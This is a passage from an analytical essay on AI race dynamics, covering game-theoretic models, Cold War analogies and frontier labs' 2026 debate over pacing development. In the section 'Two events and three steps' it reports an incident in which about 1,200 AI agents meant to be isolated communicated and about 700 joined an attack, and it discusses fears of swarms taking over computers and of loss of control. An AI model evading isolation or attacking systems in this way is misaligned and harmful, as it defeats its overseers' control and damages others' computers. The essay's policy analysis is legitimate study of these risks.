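| Lab races | 8 | 4 |

If two labs would each rather hold back together than beat the other, perhaps because they fear the accidents that come with rushing, but each would least like to hold back alone, they are in an assurance game. Each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't.

Let *q* be the lab's confidence that its rival will pace, from 0 to 1. On average, pacing is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 2/3, so the lab should pace only if it is at least that confident. At 80% confidence, pacing is worth 8 and racing 7.2. At 50%, pacing is worth 5 and racing 6.

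A lab whose confidence in its rival falls from 80% to 50% will therefore race, even though nothing about the technology, its dangers or its profits has changed. If both labs hear that a race is inevitable and lose confidence in each other, both will race. They each get 4 instead of 10, and each can cite the other's behaviour as proof that the prediction was right. This can happen even if both prefer pacing, because a lab that trusts its rival's intentions may still race if it thinks the rival distrusts *it*.

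If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, racing is worth 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which is more than 10*q* at every level of confidence. Even a lab that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Changing the labs' beliefs about each other would not stop them from racing. Somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a penalty worth 4 on any lab that raced alone. That would bring the 12 back down to 8, and a lab's best choice would again depend on how confident it was that its rival would pace.

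Much of the dispute over whether an AI race is inevitable is therefore about which of these games developers are in. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that if so, racing is also extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the system and undermining liberal democracy.

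Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that the game AI developers are playing depends on facts such as how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one developer's precautions protect everyone else, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. People who agree about everyone's motives can still disagree about all of these facts. She also pointed out that real developers, unlike the players in a simple model, can talk to each other, make commitments and ask governments to regulate them.

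### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), assumes that teams will race and predicts how much safety they will give up. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

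A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much skill matters. When *μ* is large, differences in ability are so great that a team can gain little by skimping on safety.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same level of safety and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety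 when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
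|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk rises with more teams and falls when skill matters more or the teams are less hostile. The one exception is that adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes it less likely that all of them are weak.

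Surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leader's level of safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

The model has no variable for the belief that a race is inevitable, but it does have one for enmity, *e*, which is partly a belief about what a rival would do after winning. Suppose two teams that know nothing about their capabilities each come to think that the other's success would be as bad as a catastrophe, so enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. If *μ* is 1, the risk rises from zero to 50%. In the model's terms, a politician who warns of what will happen if China wins is arguing for a higher value of *e*.

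However, no team in the model can decline to race, so the model assumes a race and can't show that one is unavoidable. It also assumes that teams don't learn how to make AI safer by taking longer. The danger it finds in information comes from teams knowing how capable their rivals are, whereas labs in an assurance game need to know whether their rivals are keeping a promise to pace. Ideally, inspectors would report whether a lab is keeping that promise without revealing how capable it is.

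### Money, recruits and inspectors

The belief that AI progress is inevitable can also speed it up by attracting investment. Biggs describes how Charles Ponzi's fraudulent scheme grew in Boston in 1920. Early investors' money made it look credible, later investors' money paid the promised returns, and the sums invested quadrupled every month until the scheme collapsed. Dean's point that talk of inevitability helps AI companies raise money suggests a similar cycle. But Ponzi never made the trades he had promised, whereas AI companies can use the money to train better models, so the belief in progress can become true and stay true.

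Belief in a race may also help create one through recruitment. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, noted that research groups were already competing for a limited pool of talented people. A researcher who thinks somebody will build advanced AI soon has a reason to join the lab most likely to do it, and joining strengthens that lab and alarms its competitors.

The belief can also hold back work on verification, the means of checking whether others are keeping an agreement. A government that is sure no AI treaty could work has little reason to fund research into inspecting data centres. If a crisis later makes both sides want a treaty, they may fail to agree because nobody has developed the inspections, and the sceptics will appear to have been right. This is speculative, but governments would give up little by developing inspections anyway, since doing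 so doesn't commit them to a treaty.

Safety research, too, can be less useful in a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that much of it consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that couldn't stop if it were. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long.

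A prediction can also help prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". President Kennedy's fear that nuclear weapons would spread to many more countries helped build support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is part of the reason they didn't. Belief in rapid AI progress can likewise lead people to prepare earlier. Armstrong and colleagues were analysing AI races nine years before ChatGPT because they took powerful AI seriously, and the company leaders who called for pacing in September 2026 also expect AI to advance very quickly. Believing that powerful AI is coming gives people a reason to work on safety, but also believing that nobody can avoid a race discourages them from the parts of that work that need a rival's cooperation.

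### Is China racing?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one and of somebody winning it. They argued that even if nobody was racing yet, the talk might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and might make conflict more likely.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence was largely a fiction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found no support for it in China's public rhetoric, its investment or how it concentrated its resources. In an article for The Wire China the same year, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They wrote that the government wanted companies throughout the economy to adopt AI and showed no sign of funding anything like the Manhattan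 Project. They argued that the real race was between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added evidence from outside China. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many frontier models. A government that thought it was in a race for world domination would probably not have allowed this.

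Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. If the idea was false, this fits one of the ways Biggs says self-fulfilling prophecies begin, in which someone gains by getting others to believe something false. He adds that the most convincing advocates often believe it themselves.

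There is evidence on the other side. Much of what Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote concerned the Chinese state, and Chinese companies may have different aims. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, cite a report that the head of Alibaba had made AGI the company's main objective. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement to limit the second. But in October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

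If China does start racing, people who warned of a race will say they saw it coming, and their critics will say that American export controls and talk of winning provoked it. Nobody can observe what China would have done if Americans had believed something else, but internal Chinese documents could provide some evidence. It would support the critics if officials had justified a crash programme mainly as a response to American policy, and the people who gave the warning if officials had justified it by the expected profits or military power.

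### The case for racing

Amadori and colleagues call the main argument for racing the "dominance doctrine". According to this argument, once AI can do AI research, whoever has the best AI will improve it fastest, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader can then use AI to develop new weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms or cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating. Eventually it could disarm every rival with little damage to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive. He wants the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for common safety rules.

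If that is right, a country that paces its development alone risks permanent domination, and it would be irresponsible to take that risk based on a hope about its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out further arguments for racing before replying to them. Faster progress would bring cures and economic growth sooner. It might not harm safety research much, because researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying it. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case that accelerating AGI could make relations between the powers more stable.

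Acting on a belief about a rival can be reasonable even if the belief turns out to be false. Biggs explains that people do this when one kind of mistake would do far more harm than the other and waiting is dangerous. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank wastes an afternoon, while one who leaves it in a failing bank may lose everything. The comparison applies to an AI race only if racing unnecessarily does little harm.

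Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would be a very expensive one. They begin with payoffs that favour racing and revise them in three steps:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

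The risks of an AI race include preventive war, nuclear instability, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and loss of human control. Technical work on AI's goals addresses only some of these. Reducing the others requires laws and treaties, which take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals, because it may need a very large lead to do so, and rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre before the lead becomes that large. Countries can gain from cooperating by sharing safety research and making agreements backed by inspections and penalties.

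The last step matters most because it makes holding back the better choice for a country that trusts its rival enough. Before that step, with the payoffs in the third row, a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, since it gets 3 either way, and it gains if its rival races, so it would race if it had the slightest doubt about its rival. Once cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, a country needs to be only one-third confident that its rival will hold back, compared with two-thirds in the example of the two labs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters. Both examples have the same order, so the order shows that trust could be enough to make holding back the better choice, but not how much trust a country needs.

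They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think nobody can be certain of that, partly because a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. This is a good reply to someone who calls the race inevitable, but it is less useful to a government that thinks its rival will *probably* race. That government's best course may be to find out more and to make restraint safer for both sides.

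One proposal is deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. That would make it less attractive for a state to race alone, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether to recommend it. If data centres became hard to sabotage, states might be able to threaten them only with missiles.

The case for holding back would be much stronger if a race were likely to end with nobody in control of AI. Being dominated by a rival might then be better than both sides racing, in which case a country would do best to hold back even if its rival didn't. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger in an AI race, since earlier arms races also carried the risk of war and defeat. The likelihood of losing control remains one of the main disagreements between people who want to race and people who don't.

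### Forty-three simulated races

Some researchers have studied these pressures through Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams represent governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, as they develop ever more powerful AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all.

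In the games, the companies usually ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. Players typically split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military action to stop the other from deploying its AI. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it. Even when players agreed to slow down, they often deceived one another. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

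TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

That announcement also shows why the games are weak evidence. The link between chip exports and an invasion came from the moderator, so the players were partly discovering what the game's designers already believed. The designers also built the game to resemble a race and to make players aware of AI's dangers, so it can't show whether a race would start without that set-up. No player's country or savings were at stake. The findings are what the three lead facilitators recalled to an independent interviewer, not a count of what happened in each game. The games do show how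 quickly well-informed people can talk themselves into a confrontation when they start by assuming they are rivals.

### Two rivals who were behind

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the leaders of the American bomb effort, thought the Germans might be ahead by as much as a year.

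German army officials decided early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The Americans spent about $2 billion on their bomb project, roughly a thousand times what Germany spent on nuclear research. They had a working reactor by December 1942, which the Germans never achieved.

The Americans' fear was reasonable, because they had little information and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. But the project continued after that fear had ended. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, whose own nuclear research had barely begun.

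The project also helped start another race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too. The secrecy the Americans had imposed to keep Germany from catching up had alerted the Soviet Union, although Soviet spies would probably have found out about the project anyway.

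The missile gap was a simpler error. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling dangerously behind, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

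| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, 1958 | 1,000 |
| US intelligence estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later historians' usual figure | About 4 |

The United States already had dozens of intercontinental missiles by then, and about 80 more on submarines. Satellite photographs had revealed the mistake, but Kennedy's government went on to build a force of more than 1,000 land-based missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s and had overtaken the United States by about 1970. The Americans ended up outnumbered, as they had feared, partly because they had built so many missiles while they were ahead. The Soviet leaders' humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also gave them a strong motive to build.

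Two cases are too few to show that feared rivals are usually behind. On 20 September 1949 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. A government can also be wrong to trust a rival, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

AI may be even easier to misjudge than planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that it is harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

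## How frontier labs have used and revised the argument

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that since it would happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December, he and Musk founded OpenAI with several researchers. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

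In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

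### Careful people at the front

Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic justifies its existence in much the same way. In the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, the company calls its work a calculated bet. It reasons that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

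This argument requires only a fairly weak inevitability claim, that somebody will build powerful AI before long. It also requires the replaceability argument to be false, since there would be no reason to found a careful lab if it made no difference who built AI. Its supporters less often mention a third premise, that a new lab reduces risk by more than it adds by speeding up the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team to the two-team race with a 50% chance of disaster raises that chance to 67%. But the model assumes that every team has the same motives, so it excludes the possibility Anthropic is counting on, that the new team will be more careful than the others.

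In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how one careful company is supposed to improve the rest, an effect he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract employees. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. His only evidence is his own recollection, but the mechanism is plausible because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers.

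Amodei admits that while a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, its lead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the added influence on standards isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place, though Amodei says the example would be less powerful.

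In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months. The company had a working chatbot in 2022 and held it back partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. The episode showed that Anthropic could hold back a product, but that doing so alone would not stop other companies from releasing theirs.

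### "Fundamentally untenable"

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", a line Quartz quoted. He meant that powerful AI was bound to arrive, and he thought it could come within one or two years. But he believed the outcome was still open, and that humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully.

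He wrote that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, so if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, he said authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is so valuable to them and nobody could enforce a ban. In a 2025 interview he had also named a domestic obstacle, saying that "many trillions of dollars of capital" were lined up against even a slight slowdown.

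Amodei cited China as a separate reason for his larger claim that nobody can stop AI development, rather than inferring it from his own company's inability to stop it. But he did see a path to "a slight moderation in AI development". He thought that if democracies denied their rivals advanced chips, they would gain a few years' lead and could use some of it to build AI more carefully.

In the same essay, Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. One reader of the essay asked why this didn't also apply to pessimism about slowing down. It is a good question, since that pessimism can be self-fulfilling too.

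Mowshowitz complained that Amodei hadn't discussed building the capacity to slow down in case it became necessary. He also quoted Harlan Stewart's criticism that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company wrote that it should assume AI might be extremely hard to make safe unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action might be justified eventually, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

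### The end of a unilateral promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was its best-known attempt to bind itself. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised not to train models above certain capability levels unless it already had adequate safety measures for them. If its safety work fell behind, it would have to pause, whatever its competitors were doing.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. Under the new policy, the company would publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

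Anthropic's old promise to pause whatever its rivals did was a way to give them some assurance that they could pause too, and the new policy gives that up. But a promise that a company would break under pressure doesn't assure anyone, and Kaplan may have been right that Anthropic would not have wanted to keep this one.

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark explained Anthropic's view of pauses at more length in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. They wanted the world to have the option of a joint pause, and expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

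This is how a player in an assurance game would talk. Favaro and Clark worried mainly about verification. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, it uses general-purpose equipment, and a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. They noted that countries had managed to verify arms treaties, such as the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, but only after decades of building methods and trust. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on AI's effects on society, promised to work on the problem, which partly answered Mowshowitz's complaint about capacity.

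Amodei was asking for stricter regulation by then too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to airliners and proposed that independent experts test the most powerful models. Governments could then block any that posed unacceptable risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that made those risks worse. But he warned against regulating ahead of the evidence, and most of his proposals concerned which models companies could release, not how fast they could develop new ones.

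### The employees ask first

In July, over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that development could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for pacing this kind of development.

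The letter's signatories wanted the option to slow down, but they did not ask anybody to do so yet. They attributed the race to a lack of tools rather than treating it as inevitable. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, which is a sensible aim in an assurance game.

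DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that no chief executives had signed, though OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders had. In February, Kaplan, one of the founders who signed, had defended giving up a unilateral promise, which is consistent with his asking in July for the means to make a joint one.

### Two events and three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of two things that had changed his mind was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. Anthropic had already reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every four months instead of every seven.

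The other was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 AI agents, supposed to be isolated from one another during a test, had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over computers across the whole internet. He thought every frontier lab should act as if the incident had happened to it, because milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

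His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks. Parts of this could break competition law, so they would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

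Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step would make a later promise to slow down easier to believe, but it would not slow anything by itself. The other two steps depend on companies and governments that Anthropic doesn't control.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said the question had always been how anyone would use the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 models had become a "gold mine" for safety research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

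This is an argument that a pause in 2023 would have been useless, not that it would have been impossible. It is reasonable, though some of the delay could have gone into building institutions and methods of verification, which don't require powerful models. His September explanation also leaves out his earlier objection that a pause wasn't feasible. In 2025 he had called stopping the technology "just not possible", and in January 2026 he had called even substantially slowing it untenable.

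### What the other leaders endorsed

Altman replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, which was the one step Anthropic was taking alone. In a blueprint for federal AI rules, OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not any single lab, company or interest group.

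Others agreed in more general terms. Parekh's newsletter post on the pacing debate, *AI* (2026), lists Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who said yes within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Hassabis had already said, when asked at Davos in January, that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

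These public endorsements of an industry slowdown matter mainly because they give lab leaders more reason to believe that rivals might cooperate. An endorsement does not oblige a company to delay any particular model, and a company that intends to race could still make one.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, contains a draft framework for legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, submit to testing by the government or organisations it licenses, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could stop them from training or releasing models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities.

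The most novel proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve their successors. Amodei considers it dangerous to let models build their successors without human involvement, but he sees AI's role in research as a spectrum, with routine work such as filtering data at the harmless end. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a lab trains a significantly more capable model, during which the lab could not use that model to make future ones more capable.

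Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. It also announced several other measures:

- It delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as willing to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by then.
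- It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security from the teams that make models more capable, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. Parekh adds that this will last until its systems for detecting misuse improve.

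The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed by how little a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude would achieve. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that AI would escape human control after six more generations. The waits would delay this by only 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. He had previously compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but now thought 85 was closer.

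On the same assumptions, the waits Amodei wants the law to impose would add between 360 and 540 days, close to the extra year or two he said could make a large difference. So his legislative proposal roughly fits his stated goal, while Anthropic's own wait falls far short of it. He is willing to wait much longer if his competitors must do so too.

Häggström thinks that isn't good enough. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, unconditionally. He favours a strategy its supporters call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". This disagreement resembles the one over George the chemist, but here the two sides also disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Favaro and Clark expect that someone else would take the lead, while supporters of stopping hope that such a dramatic act would change what governments and other labs do.

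### Has any lab slowed down?

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is the clearest case so far. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks, so a lab that started six weeks late and made up none of the time would be behind by roughly that much.

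A company that delays a model may make up some of the time, because its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and the delayed model could start from a better design. Pausing a model's general release also doesn't stop the company from using it internally, and internal use is what drives recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't easily tell what Anthropic's schedule would otherwise have been. Embedded evaluators could check, which is a good argument for having them.

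The wider industry offers less evidence of restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) pointed out in late September that, since endorsing pacing, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released models that beat their previous ones. Many of the same leaders had signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and then sped up. That record is a better reason for doubt than the new releases, which are weak evidence because the companies had probably trained those models before September.

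By 5 December, one company had announced a modest delay but had not yet completed it. This is enough to refute the claim that a frontier lab can never risk waiting, but it is little evidence of whether the industry will slow down for long enough to matter.

### What changed in Amodei's argument

The main texts of 2026 compare as follows:

| | Stopping or pausing | Slowing down | What Anthropic would do alone |
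|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | Untenable | Slightly, by using a lead over autocracies | Safety research, monitoring and disclosure |
| Favaro and Clark, June | A good option if others verifiably join | Probably good, if it is possible | Research how to verify a pause |
| Amodei, September | Not what pacing means | Necessary | Admit embedded evaluators |
| Amodei, November | "Infeasible and undesirable" | Necessary, and the law should require it | Wait 14 days, delay training and more |

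The texts give little evidence that Amodei had come to trust his Chinese rivals. In November he still wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and still wanted tighter chip controls. He may have become more hopeful about American labs, since over a thousand of their employees had asked for a way to slow down. But he gave other reasons for changing his mind. Both events in the September essay are about how dangerous AI has become, not what a competitor would do.

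He seems to have kept most of his old premise but drawn a new conclusion from it. He still believes that someone will build powerful AI and that careful developers should be at the front. In January he already wanted democracies to use part of their lead to proceed more cautiously. Now he wants them to use more of it, because he thinks the danger is nearer and the time gained would be more useful.

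He doesn't acknowledge, though, that part of his position has changed since January, when he said a substantial slowdown was untenable. He also wrote then that powerful AI might be one or two years away. If so, an extra year or two could double the time available, which most people would call a substantial slowdown.

Evidence of danger can make a slowdown more feasible as well as more desirable. If the Hugging Face incident frightened OpenAI too, racing alone became less attractive to both companies. In the earlier example of two labs, shared fear could cut the value of racing alone from 12 to 8, and both would then hold back if they trusted each other enough. Amodei doesn't make this argument explicitly, but it would explain how he could reasonably become more optimistic about pacing without thinking better of anyone's character.

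### Is it a way to protect a lead?

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf suspects that good intentions have given way to commercial ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous, and writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race. Under these proposals, the government would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He also remarks that Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off selling shares to the public.

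Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later Amodei announced the training delay, and Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading. Investors evidently did not think caution would ruin the company. Some may have thought it would help, for example by making strict regulation or a disastrous accident less likely.

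The leading lab has a reason to like a slowdown that applies to everyone. If it is three months ahead and every lab stops for three months, it is still three months ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A unilateral delay, by contrast, gives competitors a chance to catch up. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month to use for safety work. If that is right, a six-week delay could put it behind a competitor.

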